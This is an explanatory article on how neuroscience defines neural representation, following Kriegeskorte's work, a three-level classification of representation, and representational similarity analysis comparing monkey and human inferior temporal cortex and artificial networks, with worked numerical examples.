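# Neural representation as population activity: Kriegeskorte's definition and its use on artificial networks

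## What it means for a pattern of activity to represent something

In its most common neuroscientific sense, a neural representation is a pattern of activity across many neurons that carries information about something and that the rest of the brain uses. The pattern can represent an object in view, a sound, a remembered place or a movement about to begin. Computer scientists also use the word "representation" for activity inside artificial neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes a number to the next layer. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, has worked since the 2000s on making the idea of representation precise enough to measure. He and his colleagues compare brains with one another and with artificial networks by the patterns of activity that the same stimuli produce in each.

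Neuroscientists use the word "representation" far more often than they define it. For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) emailed 266 researchers who had published brain studies and asked for their intuitive definition. About half of them worked on place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, and half applied pattern classifiers to brain scans. Of the 102 who answered, all but one mentioned both something neural and something in the environment. Vilarroya then drafted a minimal definition that most of them could probably accept: a pattern of neural activity that "stands for some environmental feature" in the workings of the brain. The problem is that respondents explained "stands for" in compatible but different ways, some as pointing, some as carrying information, some as coding and some as mapping or mirroring.

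### Patterns, profiles and features

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, start from a table they call U. A researcher shows a set of stimuli, records a set of units, and writes down one number for each combination of stimulus and unit. A unit is any single element the researcher records, whether a neuron, an artificial neuron, or a voxel (a small cube of tissue in a brain scan). For a neuron, the number might be its firing rate, averaged over several showings of the same stimulus. The table below uses invented numbers.

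| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cat | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Black cat | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| White van | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Black van | 6 | 0 | 5 |

Each row is an activity pattern, the activities of all units for one stimulus. Each column is an activity profile, the activities of one unit for all stimuli, which neuroscientists also call the unit's tuning. A feature is a property that has a value for each stimulus. "Is a cat" has the values 1, 1, 0, 0 down the table, and "is black" has 0, 1, 0, 1.

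Unit 3 responds equally to every stimulus, so its activity carries no information about which one is present. Unit 1 responds more to cats than to vans on average, but it also responds more to black things than to white ones, and its response to the black van is stronger than its response to the white cat. No threshold on unit 1 can therefore separate the cats from the vans, and the same is true of unit 2. The sum of the two units' responses does separate them, because it is 14 for each cat and 6 for each van. Unit 1's response minus unit 2's separates the colours, since it is 6 for each black thing and −6 for each white one. A threshold of 5 on unit 1 alone also separates black from white, but separating cats from vans requires both units.

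The adding and subtracting are small examples of decoding. A decoder is a model trained to predict a feature from activity patterns. Researchers studying artificial networks usually call it a probe. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of the unit activities and, for a yes-or-no feature, compares the sum with a threshold. Here the weights 1, 1, 0 and a threshold of 10 pick out the cats, so "is a cat" is linearly decodable from these three units.

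Patterns can contain information in a format that a linear decoder cannot use. An example is the feature "is a white cat or a black van". All four patterns differ, so anyone with a list of them could look the feature up. But the patterns for the white cat and the black van add up to (10, 10, 10), and so do the patterns for the black cat and the white van. The two pairs therefore get the same total score whatever weights the decoder uses, so both members of one pair cannot score above a threshold while both members of the other score below it.

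Neuroscientists care about linear decoders because a single neuron can plausibly compute a weighted sum of its inputs. A neuron further along could therefore extract the same information as a linear decoder, so neuroscientists often call linearly decodable information "explicit". However, a decoder can succeed without finding a general difference between categories. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a decoder could tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog using recordings from almost any stage of the visual system, including the retina, because two different images produce different patterns nearly everywhere. Using more photographs does not fix this if the researcher trains and tests the decoder on the same ones, since it has one weight per unit and can fit itself to the set. The researcher can check for a general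 difference by testing the decoder on cats and dogs that were not in the training set.

### One neuron or many

The older way to study the table is one column, or neuron, at a time. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats and found neurons in the primary visual cortex that fired most at one orientation and less as the edge tilted away from it in either direction. In *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) point out an ambiguity in treating such a neuron as representing its preferred edge. A neuron that prefers vertical edges may respond equally to an edge leaning 20 degrees left and one leaning 20 degrees right. A second neuron with a different preference can distinguish them. In a population code, many units carry the content jointly and no unit carries it alone.

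The motor cortex, a region that helps to control movement, supplied an early and very clear case. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, analysed 475 neurons from two rhesus monkeys that reached from a central point towards targets in eight directions. Each neuron fired most for reaches in its own preferred direction and progressively less as the reach turned away from it. The tuning was broad, so many neurons took part in any one reach. The three researchers treated each neuron as casting a vote. The vote points in the neuron's preferred direction, and its length is the change in the neuron's firing rate during the reach in question. Adding the votes gives what they named the population vector:

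P(M) = w₁(M)C₁ + w₂(M)C₂ + … + w₄₇₅(M)C₄₇₅

Here M is the movement, Cᵢ is the preferred direction of neuron i, and wᵢ(M) is the size of its vote. With votes computed from each neuron's fitted tuning curve, the sum pointed on average 14.6 degrees away from the actual reach. Georgopoulos and colleagues tried twelve ways of sizing the votes. The average error ranged from 9.8 to 34.9 degrees, and the two methods that used raw firing rates did worst. The vector's direction became steadier as they included more neurons, but improved little beyond about 150. The vector also pointed the right way before the arm moved, in one example by 160 milliseconds, so it was not just a response to the movement.

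In the same decade, connectionists, a group of psychologists and computer scientists that included Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, argued for the same arrangement in artificial networks. They called it a distributed representation: each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. One advantage is capacity, since ten on-off units can stand for only ten things if each thing has its own unit, but can form 1,024 different patterns. Another is generalisation, because if similar things have similar patterns, whatever the network learns about one of them carries over to the others. A drawback is that different combinations of objects can produce the same pattern. With the responses in the invented table, if the units simply added their responses to two objects seen together, a white cat beside a black van would produce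 the same pattern, (10, 10, 10), as a black cat beside a white van.

Both ways of reading the table remain useful. Rows and columns contain the same numbers, and tuning completely determines the patterns. The population view changes what a researcher treats as having content. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) observe that neuroscientists and deep-learning researchers have separately concluded that the activity profiles of individual neurons are often not enough to explain how a system computes. Superposition, in which an artificial network encodes more features than it has units, is a further reason for this conclusion.

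### Kriegeskorte's definition and the clause on use

Kriegeskorte's definition of representation grew stricter between 2013 and 2019. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) took the population view that it is "the pattern of activity across neurons that represents the content". They also described neural activity as having the function of representing, with successful behaviour as the ultimate aim, but they did not make this function part of the definition. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) did. For them, a pattern represents information about the world if it "serves the function" of conveying that information to downstream regions, which receive the signal later and use the information to produce successful behaviour. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) broadened the content that a representation can have. Their glossary defines a representation as a pattern of brain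 activity that serves the purpose of conveying information, which may specify perceptions, thoughts, actions or any other mental content.

Under Kriegeskorte's definition, calling activity a representation implies both that it contains information and that downstream neurons use that information in a way that contributes to behaviour. A researcher can test the second claim by changing the activity and watching what the animal or person does.

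It is easy to lose the half of the definition that requires the system to use the pattern. Shortening the definition to "a pattern across units that systematically encodes features" does no harm in much everyday laboratory work, but the short version also admits patterns that the system never uses. The invented table satisfies it whether or not anything in the system uses the activity of units 1 and 2. A researcher could train a decoder on those units and reach perfect accuracy even if the animal used a different group of neurons to tell cats from vans.

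The words "function" and "purpose" also allow a definition of representation to cover errors. A state with a purpose can fail at it, as a smoke alarm does when it sounds for burnt toast, whereas a correlation can only be strong or weak. Most people who use the word "representation" want it to include errors and illusions, so a definition based on correlation alone seems inadequate.

### Information, usable information, used information

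Kriegeskorte returned to these distinctions in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. The paper sorts existing definitions of representation into three levels rather than proposing a single definition. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, or be in a format the system could use, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, so that it has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour.

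The retina shows why the choice of level matters. When light from a cat reaches the retina, the resulting signals carry the information that the object is a cat, because everything the brain learns about the object by sight comes through them. At Level 1, the retina therefore represents object identity, and does so at least as well as any later stage of vision, because processing can preserve or destroy information in the signal but cannot add to it. This result is awkward because a large share of the primate brain processes signals from the eye, and at Level 1 that processing can seem only to lose information.

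Level 1 also cannot identify some misrepresentations. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and then reaches left for an object on the right. The mistake seems to come from a misrepresentation in the visual system, but Level 1 gives no grounds for saying so, because a flipped image is exactly as informative as an upright one and the statistical dependence of brain activity on the scene has not changed. Level 1 also does not determine exactly what a neuron represents. A neuron in the primary visual cortex that fires for an edge also correlates with the boundary between two objects and with a scrap of texture, so at Level 1 it represents all of them at once. By the same standard, heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight.

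Level 1 usage is fairly common in machine learning, where people routinely call the activity of any hidden layer a representation of the input. This loose usage is useful because it lets them compare representations, for instance by how cleanly they separate independent factors or how easy they make a task to learn, without first settling whether the activity counts as a representation in a stricter sense. The risk is that a reader may take a Level 1 result as a claim about how the network works.

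At Level 2, the retina no longer counts as representing objects, if a usable format means a linearly decodable one. The retinal patterns for different kinds of object are so entangled that no weighted sum can separate them, just as no weighted sum could find "white cat or black van" in the table. Several stages later, in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, linear decoders do recover properties of objects. On this view, the stages between reformat information that the retina already carries. Baker and colleagues add that a format is always usable by some particular reader. A person's own visual system can extract objects from that person's retina, just as someone with the key can read an encrypted file. The claim that the retina lacks a usable representation of cats is therefore a claim about linear decoders and other simple readers.

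Level 2 also allows for error. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, responded to the outlet just as it does to a face. At Level 1, the region would correctly represent "face or outlet". Its response becomes a mistake once the researcher assumes that its task is to find other people. Two scientists who disagree about what an animal is trying to do, or about which decoder is realistic, can therefore disagree about what its brain represents, and Level 2 cannot settle the disagreement. Level 2 also cannot show whether a decodable state has any effect, or whether later stages read it in a way that fits the researcher's label.

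Evidence for Level 3 comes mostly from interventions, which are deliberate changes to internal activity. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Together, these findings are much stronger evidence than decoding could provide that the region's activity represents faces. Explaining an error at Level 3 means finding the state that produced that particular mistake, such as the one that made a hand close on empty air, whereas a Level 2 account explains only why that type of mistake is possible. A Level 3 account can also correctly describe the wearer of prism glasses as someone whose brain receives good information about the object's position but misuses it.

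A causal role alone does not determine what a pattern of activity represents. Damage to the retina abolishes object recognition, so retinal activity certainly has a causal role in it. But the same damage abolishes the perception of colour, motion and light, so it would be strange to conclude that the retina represents object identity in particular. Baker and colleagues make the same point with frogs. Researchers have known for decades that a region called the optic tectum responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the frog's snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether the activity there represents "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also leaves out information that a system has stored but cannot yet use. For example, a person who has memorised the sound of a sentence in a foreign language has stored information that will be useful once they learn the language, but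 it guides almost nothing they do now.

Baker and colleagues insist that the levels are tools for different questions and that the third is not simply the best. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they informally polled visitors to their poster about the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody reported the reverse. The sample was small and self-selected, but this is what one would expect if researchers find it easier to believe that a representation is used than to get evidence for it.

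Kriegeskorte's definition from 2018 onwards belongs at Level 3 of the classification he helped to write, because it requires that later regions use the information. His best-known method, which compares systems by the distances between their activity patterns, belongs at Level 2, as does linear decoding. A match between two systems on either measure is evidence about what information they contain and in what format, but testing whether either system uses that information requires a different experiment.

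### The brain as a dynamical system

Some neuroscientists prefer to explain the brain without representations. They treat it as a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time according to rules, and try to find those rules. In motor cortex, for example, researchers have modelled activity during a reach as something close to an oscillation. Oscillations are convenient building blocks for the rise and fall of muscle activity, and the model accounts for features of single neurons that seem odd if each neuron is expected to signal a direction. In such a model, a neuron need not represent anything. It helps move the arm, and its correlation with the direction of the reach may be a by-product.

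Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen accept that describing the brain as a dynamical system is fundamental, because it captures the physical mechanism, and complete, because in principle it should account for everything the brain does. But they argue that a complete description doesn't necessarily provide understanding, and they compare the brain to a computer. A computer is also a dynamical system, of charges and currents, and someone could describe it accurately in those terms. But interpreting the charges as data and instructions gives a much shorter description, an algorithm, which explains what all the activity achieves.

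The comparison with a computer only partly supports them. Engineers designed the computer so that certain voltages would count as ones and zeros, so that interpretation is sure to fit. No one designed a code for the brain, and whether it has one that can be described as briefly is an empirical question. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen acknowledge at the end of their review that the search might uncover "no core of meaning", only dynamics. Six years earlier, Kriegeskorte and Kievit had similarly conceded that if researchers could predict behaviour and the responses of neurons throughout the brain, they might not need the concept of representation at all. Researchers cannot yet make such predictions for brains.

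### From brains to artificial networks

Anyone who has an artificial network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, can compute its response to any input exactly. By Kriegeskorte and Kievit's condition, the concept of representation should then be dispensable. In practice, people who have all the weights still cannot explain how a large network does what it does. They use representations for the reason Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen gave, to get a description short enough to understand.

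In an artificial network, software can record the activity of every unit in every layer, so the table U has no missing columns. Brain recordings provide only a sample of hundreds or thousands of neurons out of a vastly larger number, or voxels that each blur together the activity of a great many neurons. This difference matters most when a decoder fails. A failure on brain scans may only mean that the information was too local or too brief for the scanner to detect. Recording a complete layer rules out that explanation, though the layer may still contain the information in a format that the decoder can't extract.

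Brains and artificial networks also differ in noise. The brain's response to a picture varies from one showing to the next, because its prior state is never quite the same and the first showing leaves traces that alter the second. Researchers average over repetitions and correct for the remaining noise. An artificial network with fixed weights and any deliberate randomness switched off returns the same activity for the same input every time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. However, a linear decoder applied to a layer with thousands of units has thousands of weights, and if there are fewer inputs than units, it can often fit any labelling, even a random one. Decoders therefore need to be tested on new inputs, just as they do with brains.

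Linear decodability is easier to justify as a criterion in many artificial networks than in neuroscience. Neuroscientists use it to approximate what a downstream neuron could do, but the approximation is shaky because no single neuron receives input from the whole of the primary visual cortex. In many artificial networks, the next layer does begin by computing weighted sums over all the units of the layer before, so it could pick up a linearly decodable feature in a single step. Researchers can inspect the actual weights to see whether the next layer is in a position to do so.

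The largest advantage of artificial networks is in testing whether a pattern is used. Stimulating or silencing brain tissue usually affects a whole region, so it is hard to isolate the causal role of one pattern. In an artificial network, a researcher can set any unit to any value or replace one activity pattern with another, then run the rest of the network and compare the outputs, thousands of times if necessary. Baker and colleagues note that researchers studying the inner workings of large models increasingly use such Level 3 tools, but warn that full access does not make the problem trivial. As He and colleagues recall, neuroscientists have mapped every neuron and connection in the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

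## Monkey and human visual cortex: how representational similarity analysis works

Monkeys and humans both depend on the inferior temporal cortex (IT) to recognise objects. IT lies along the lower part of the temporal lobe, several processing stages after the primary visual cortex. It is hard to test whether the two species represent objects there in the same way, because the units recorded in each do not match. Researchers record monkey IT with electrodes that pick up single neurons, and human IT with a scanner whose voxels each reflect tens of thousands of neurons. Better equipment would not solve the problem, because even two monkeys have different numbers of neurons, which cannot all be paired one to one.

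If both species see the same pictures, their versions of the table U have the same rows but unrelated columns. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed first comparing the rows within each table in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). The researcher computes a distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli and enters the distances in a new table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Both the rows and the columns of an RDM represent stimuli, not units, so the researcher can compare a monkey's RDM with a human's entry by entry. This comparison is called representational similarity analysis (RSA).

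The idea came from psychology. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman had people judge how similar American states are in shape, either from outlines or from the names alone, and the two sets of judgements largely agreed. Shepard and Chipman argued that the mind's representation of a square need not be square, but that similar shapes should have similar internal representations. They called this a second-order isomorphism. Shimon Edelman developed this view in a 1998 paper, "Representation is representation of similarities", and in the same year he and his colleagues applied it to brain scans. They showed people computer-drawn animals and vehicles and arranged the objects on a plane so that those that evoked similar activity patterns lay close together. The arrangement reflected the objects' categories, as did people's judgements of similarity.

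### The steps of the analysis

The researcher first estimates an activity pattern for each stimulus. For neurons, this usually means counting spikes (the electrical pulses a neuron fires) in a short window after the stimulus appears. In a brain scan, the responses to successive pictures overlap because blood flow changes over several seconds, so the researcher fits a model that divides the signal among the pictures.

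Suppose that two systems respond to a dog, a cat and a car. The first system has two units and the second has three.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for dog | (4, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |
| Pattern for cat | (3, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Pattern for car | (0, 5) | (5, 1, 0) |
| Squared distance, dog to cat | 2 | 1 |
| Squared distance, dog to car | 32 | 21 |
| Squared distance, cat to car | 18 | 20 |

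The second step is to compute the RDM. Each entry is the squared Euclidean distance between two patterns, which is the sum of the squared differences between their values. For the dog and the cat in System 1, this is (4 − 3)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. A full RDM for three stimuli has nine entries, but the diagonal is zero and the two halves mirror each other, which leaves three distances, one for each pair of stimuli. For n stimuli there are n(n − 1)/2.

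The third step is to compare the RDMs, usually by correlating the two lists of distances. In both systems the dog and the cat are closest and the dog and the car are furthest apart, so the rank correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.90 because the distances are not in the same proportions. The systems agree this closely even though they have no units in common and different numbers of units.

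Two systems can have different geometries even when their distances have a perfect rank correlation. In System 1 the three patterns lie on a straight line, with the cat between the dog and the car, while in System 2 they form a triangle with a right angle at the cat. Researchers use rank correlation when a model predicts only which distances should be larger, and Pearson correlation when they are willing to assume a linear relationship between predicted and measured distances.

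The last step is to test whether the match could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the stimulus labels of one RDM many times and counts how often the shuffled RDM matches the other at least as well as the real one did. A standard significance test for correlations would be wrong here because changing the dog's pattern alters two of the three distances, so the distances are not independent. With three stimuli there are only six ways to assign the labels, and one of them always gives a perfect rank match in this example. A match this good would therefore arise by chance one time in six, which is why real experiments need many more stimuli.

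A permutation test of this kind applies only to the stimuli in the experiment. To estimate how much the result would vary with similar stimuli, researchers use a bootstrap. Perhaps a thousand times, they draw a new set of stimuli at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute the result. The spread of these results is an estimate of the uncertainty.

### Choosing a distance

Euclidean distance, the square root of the quantity in the table, is the straight-line distance between two points. It ignores noise, so a difference of two spikes counts the same in a neuron that responds identically every time as in one whose response varies widely.

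Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between two patterns across units. It ignores average activity and the overall strength of the pattern, so doubling every unit's response to a stimulus changes nothing. Researchers often want this, because they have already studied average activity separately. But it can change the conclusion. In System 2, the correlation distances are 0.13 for dog and cat, 1.19 for dog and car, and 1.65 for cat and car, so the order of the two larger distances is reversed. In System 1, the distance between dog and cat is zero, because with two units a correlation can only be 1 or −1. Correlation distance is also misleading when stimuli produce almost no response. The patterns are then mostly noise, so their correlation is near zero and their distance is near 1, although no decoder could tell the stimuli apart.

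Mahalanobis distance measures the difference between two patterns relative to the noise. If a and b are the two patterns, written as rows, and Σ is the table of noise variances and covariances across units, the squared distance is

(a − b) Σ⁻¹ (a − b)ᵀ

where the raised T turns a row into a column. In System 1, the dog's pattern minus the cat's is (1, −1). Suppose that each unit's noise has a variance of 1. If the noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.5, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4. If the correlation is −0.5, the distance is 1.33. When noise tends to push both units the same way, it seldom imitates a difference in which one unit goes up and the other goes down. Mahalanobis distance ignores how large the difference is in raw activity, and it assumes that the noise is the same for every stimulus. Neurons break this assumption because their responses usually vary more when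 they fire faster. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe a common remedy for one standard kind of neural noise, which is to take the square root of the firing rates first.

### The same 92 pictures in two species

Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, compared responses to 92 colour photographs. Each showed a human or animal face, a body or body part, or a natural or artificial object, alone on a grey background.

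The monkey recordings came from an earlier experiment by Roozbeh Kiani and colleagues that used more than 1,000 pictures. Two monkeys looked at a fixed point while pictures appeared for 105 milliseconds each, with no gap between them. Kiani's team recorded 674 IT neurons, one at a time, and the pattern for each picture was the neurons' average firing rates in a 140-millisecond window. Four people saw each picture for 300 milliseconds in a scanner while reporting the colour of a small cross at the centre. For each person, the researchers used the 316 IT voxels, each about 2 millimetres across, that had responded most strongly to pictures in separate scans. The researchers did not select neurons or voxels to improve the match between species.

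Ninety-two pictures make 4,186 pairs. With dissimilarity measured by correlation distance, the monkey and human representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) had a correlation of 0.49. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 shuffles of the labels produced a correlation that high.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave the distances from each RDM, without category labels, to an algorithm that repeatedly joins the closest pictures or groups of pictures. In both species, the top division separated animate from inanimate things, with fruit and vegetables on the inanimate side. Faces and bodies formed smaller clusters among the animate pictures. The algorithm put a few pictures in the wrong cluster, which the researchers thought could be due to noise.

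Two systems that split the pictures into the same large groups would have correlated RDMs even if everything else about them differed. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within groups.

| Pairs of pictures compared | Correlation between monkey and human distances |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
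| Both of humans | 0.66 |
| Both faces, human or animal | 0.31 |
| Both human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Both animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |

Most of these correlations were weaker than the overall one, but monkeys and humans agreed on more than the categories. They differed most on two pictures, an aubergine and the back of a human head, which were the only two the human participants had described as ambiguous. This suggests that IT patterns depend partly on what the viewer takes an object to be.

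The failure to find a match within human faces or within animal faces is harder to interpret. Each of those comparisons used only 12 pictures, or 66 pairs, so the test had little power. Each species may also represent faces of its own kind in a special way. Human faces were further apart in human IT than in monkey IT, but the opposite difference for monkey and ape faces was not significant.

The category structure seems to arise late in the visual system. In human IT, pairs of pictures that crossed the boundary between animate and inanimate were on average 36 percentile points further apart than pairs on the same side. In the early visual cortex, the difference was between 2 and 7 points, depending on how many voxels the researchers included. They also computed RDMs from simpler descriptions of the pictures, such as their colours and silhouettes, and from models of earlier visual areas, but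 none of these showed the category clusters. Simple visual features are therefore a less likely explanation, but they can't be ruled out, because researchers can't test every possible feature and the results can be misleading if category and appearance are correlated in the set of pictures.

The study also does not show that monkeys and humans have the same code. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the distances, although noise must explain some of the rest. Category clusters in the population do not imply that any single neuron responds to all animals and nothing else. The study did not alter activity in IT to test whether the brain uses it.

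The comparison changed both the species and the recording method, so a mismatch between the RDMs could have come from either. The RDMs matched, but it is still unclear whether distances between voxel patterns reflect distances between neural patterns at all. In *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2024) studied this with mathematics and simulations. If researchers sample single neurons at random, the expected distances are undistorted, and even 50 neurons can give a good estimate. Voxels average over neurons, which preserves changes in which all neurons become more active together but cancels much of any change in which some neurons become more active and others less. The measured geometry is therefore stretched along the direction of overall activity.

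If each voxel averaged a random selection of neurons, subtracting the mean from every voxel pattern would undo the distortion and recover the true geometry on average. Correlation distance includes this subtraction, which Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte think is why the 2008 comparison worked so well. Real voxels average neighbouring neurons, which often have similar tuning, so the correction is only approximate. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte recommend subtracting the mean and then using Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance, which avoids correlation distance's problems with weak patterns.

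### What the distances fix and what they discard

It is possible to say exactly what an RDM keeps from the original table. Multiply U by its own transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged) to get a new table, G = UUᵀ. Each entry of G is the inner product of two activity patterns, which means multiplying the two responses of each unit and adding the results. For System 1, G is:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
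|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 17 | 14 | 5 |
| Cat | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| Car | 5 | 10 | 25 |

The squared distance between stimuli i and j follows from three of these entries:

D_ij = G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij

For the dog and the car, this is 17 + 25 − 2 × 5 = 32, as before. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) divides both G and D by the number of units to make regions of different sizes comparable, and the relation still holds. The paper also shows how to recover G from D. The only information D lacks is where zero activity lies, because adding the same amount to every pattern moves all the points together and changes no distance. Once the researcher chooses an origin, such as the average pattern, D and G contain the same information.

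Rotating the whole set of points also leaves the distances unchanged. A rotation replaces U with UR, where RRᵀ is the identity table, so G becomes URRᵀUᵀ, which equals UUᵀ. Rotating System 1 by 45 degrees gives approximately (3.54, −2.12) for the dog, (3.54, −0.71) for the cat and (3.54, 3.54) for the car. The squared distances are still 2, 32 and 18. But each unit distinguished all three stimuli before the rotation, whereas now the first unit responds equally to all of them and only the second distinguishes them.

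An RDM based on Euclidean distance therefore cannot show whether information is concentrated in a few units or spread over many. The tuning of the units determines the geometry, but different tunings can produce the same geometry. This is the trade-off for not having to match units. Correlation distance is unchanged by fewer rotations, because it treats the direction in which all units rise together differently from every other direction.

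The distances determine what a linear decoder can read out if the noise is equal in all units and independent between them. For two stimuli, the best decoder projects each response onto the line that joins their two patterns. Equal and independent noise has the same spread in every direction, so the decoder's accuracy depends only on the distance between the patterns. If the noise in each unit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best decoder for System 1 distinguishes the dog from the cat about 76% of the time and the dog from the car more than 99% of the time. When the noise is uneven or correlated, the same reasoning applies to Mahalanobis distance.

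Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte extend this to any feature. If f lists the feature's values for all the stimuli, the quality of the best linear decoder depends only on fᵀGf. For a yes-or-no feature coded as 1 and −1, with equally many stimuli at each value, fᵀGf is the sum of the squared distances between stimuli with different values minus the sum of those between stimuli with the same value.

In the earlier invented table of cats and vans, the distances across the boundary for "is a cat" add up to 272 and those within the two groups add up to 144, a difference of 128. For "is black", the difference is 352 − 64 = 288, so colour is easier to decode than category. For "is a white cat or a black van", it is 208 − 208 = 0, so the distances alone are enough to show that no weighted sum can recover that feature.

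This result assumes a decoder that receives input from every unit. A neuron connected to only some of the units may miss information that the whole population carries, depending on how that information is spread across the units, which the distances do not show. Comparing whole RDMs also mixes many features together. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular similarity scores amount to the agreement between linear decoders trained on the two systems, averaged over many possible decoding targets. Two systems can therefore have a high similarity score even if their decoders for one particular feature differ.

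The geometry can show differences that decoding alone would miss. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain-scan study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger in which a decoder could distinguish colours using activity patterns from either the primary visual cortex or a later area, V4. But the distances between the patterns resembled the way people perceive colours only in V4, where similar hues had patterns that were close together.

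Kriegeskorte and Wei give another example, comparing two simulated populations that encode the orientation of an edge with different tuning widths. If each neuron responds to only a narrow range of orientations, edges 30 degrees apart can produce patterns with no active neurons in common, and the patterns for edges 90 degrees apart are then no more distant. If the tuning is broad, the distance between patterns keeps growing with the difference in angle, and the patterns lie roughly on a circle. Narrow tuning suits fine discrimination, while broad tuning makes the code more sensitive to large differences than to small ones.

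### Why noise inflates distances

Noise makes patterns look further apart than they are. If a researcher records the response to one photograph twice and treats the recordings as two stimuli, the true distance is zero. The measured distance will almost certainly be larger, because the noise differs each time and squaring turns every difference, up or down, into a positive number. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, give the size of the error. When the researcher averages over M independent runs of the experiment and divides by the number of units, the expected squared distance is

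true squared distance + (noise variance of the difference) / M

If this extra amount is the same for every pair of stimuli, it does little harm, because adding a constant to an RDM does not change its correlation with another RDM. But the amount may differ between pairs, which can distort the correlation. A stimulus with fewer repetitions has noisier patterns, so it appears further from every other stimulus. Two stimuli that always follow each other in the scanner may share some of their noise, which cancels when the researcher subtracts one pattern from the other, so they appear too close.

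Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated how this can lead to the wrong conclusion. They generated pure noise for four conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbours in the sequence, and compared the resulting distances with two models. One model grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Neither was true, so each should have been the better fit half the time. With ordinary distances, the model that grouped neighbours was the better fit about 77% of the time.

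Cross-validation removes the bias. The researcher multiplies the difference measured in one run by the same difference measured in another, instead of squaring a single difference. Suppose the recordings of the same photograph under two labels differ by (0.6, −0.4) in the first run and (−0.5, −0.3) in the second. Averaging the runs and then squaring gives 0.125. Multiplying across runs gives 0.6 × (−0.5) + (−0.4) × (−0.3) = −0.18. Researchers should not replace negative estimates like this one with zeros, because the method relies on positive and negative errors balancing out. Noise in separate runs is independent, so the average over many experiments is the true value, zero. In the simulation with four conditions, cross-validated distances brought each model back to 50%.

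The method's estimates are somewhat less precise because it discards the products of each run with itself. When the true distance is zero, the variance grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), where M is the number of runs. This doubles the variance with two runs and increases it by about 11% with ten.

Before computing distances, the researcher can whiten the patterns, which means transforming them so that the noise is equal and independent across units. The Euclidean distance between the whitened patterns is the Mahalanobis distance between the original ones. Combining whitening with cross-validation gives the "crossnobis" estimator, which is now a standard choice. Its expected value is zero when two stimuli evoke the same underlying pattern, so researchers can test a model's prediction that there is no difference between them.

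Diedrichsen and colleagues apply the same idea to the RDM. Errors in the distances from dog to cat and from dog to car are related because both distances include the noise in the dog's pattern. An ordinary correlation treats the distances as independent. Their whitened comparison accounts for the shared noise and was better at picking the right model in simulations. When the distances are not cross-validated, it is equivalent to linear centred kernel alignment, which machine-learning researchers use to compare network layers.

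### Generalising to new people and new pictures

A researcher who has tested 20 people with 92 pictures usually wants conclusions that also apply to other people and other pictures. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, found that bootstrapping both at once, by drawing a random sample of people and a random sample of pictures each time, overestimates the uncertainty because it counts measurement noise three times.

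The reason is that noise gets into every resampling. If S is the variance due to the choice of people, C the variance due to the choice of pictures, and N the variance due to noise (together with any interaction between people and pictures), the true variance of the result is S + C + N. Resampling only people gives about S + N, and resampling only pictures gives about C + N. Resampling both gives about S + C + 3N. The correction is to double the sum of the two single bootstraps and subtract the joint one:

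2(S + N) + 2(C + N) − (S + C + 3N) = S + C + N

The uncorrected method is conservative, so it is more likely to miss a real difference between models than to produce a false one. Schütt and colleagues checked the correction on simulated data, where they knew which model was true, and on recordings from mice and humans.

When researchers can adjust the weight of each feature in a model, the model may fit the brain data by chance, just as a decoder can. They should therefore fit the weights using one set of people and pictures, then test the model's predictions on different people and different pictures.

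### Alternatives and current software

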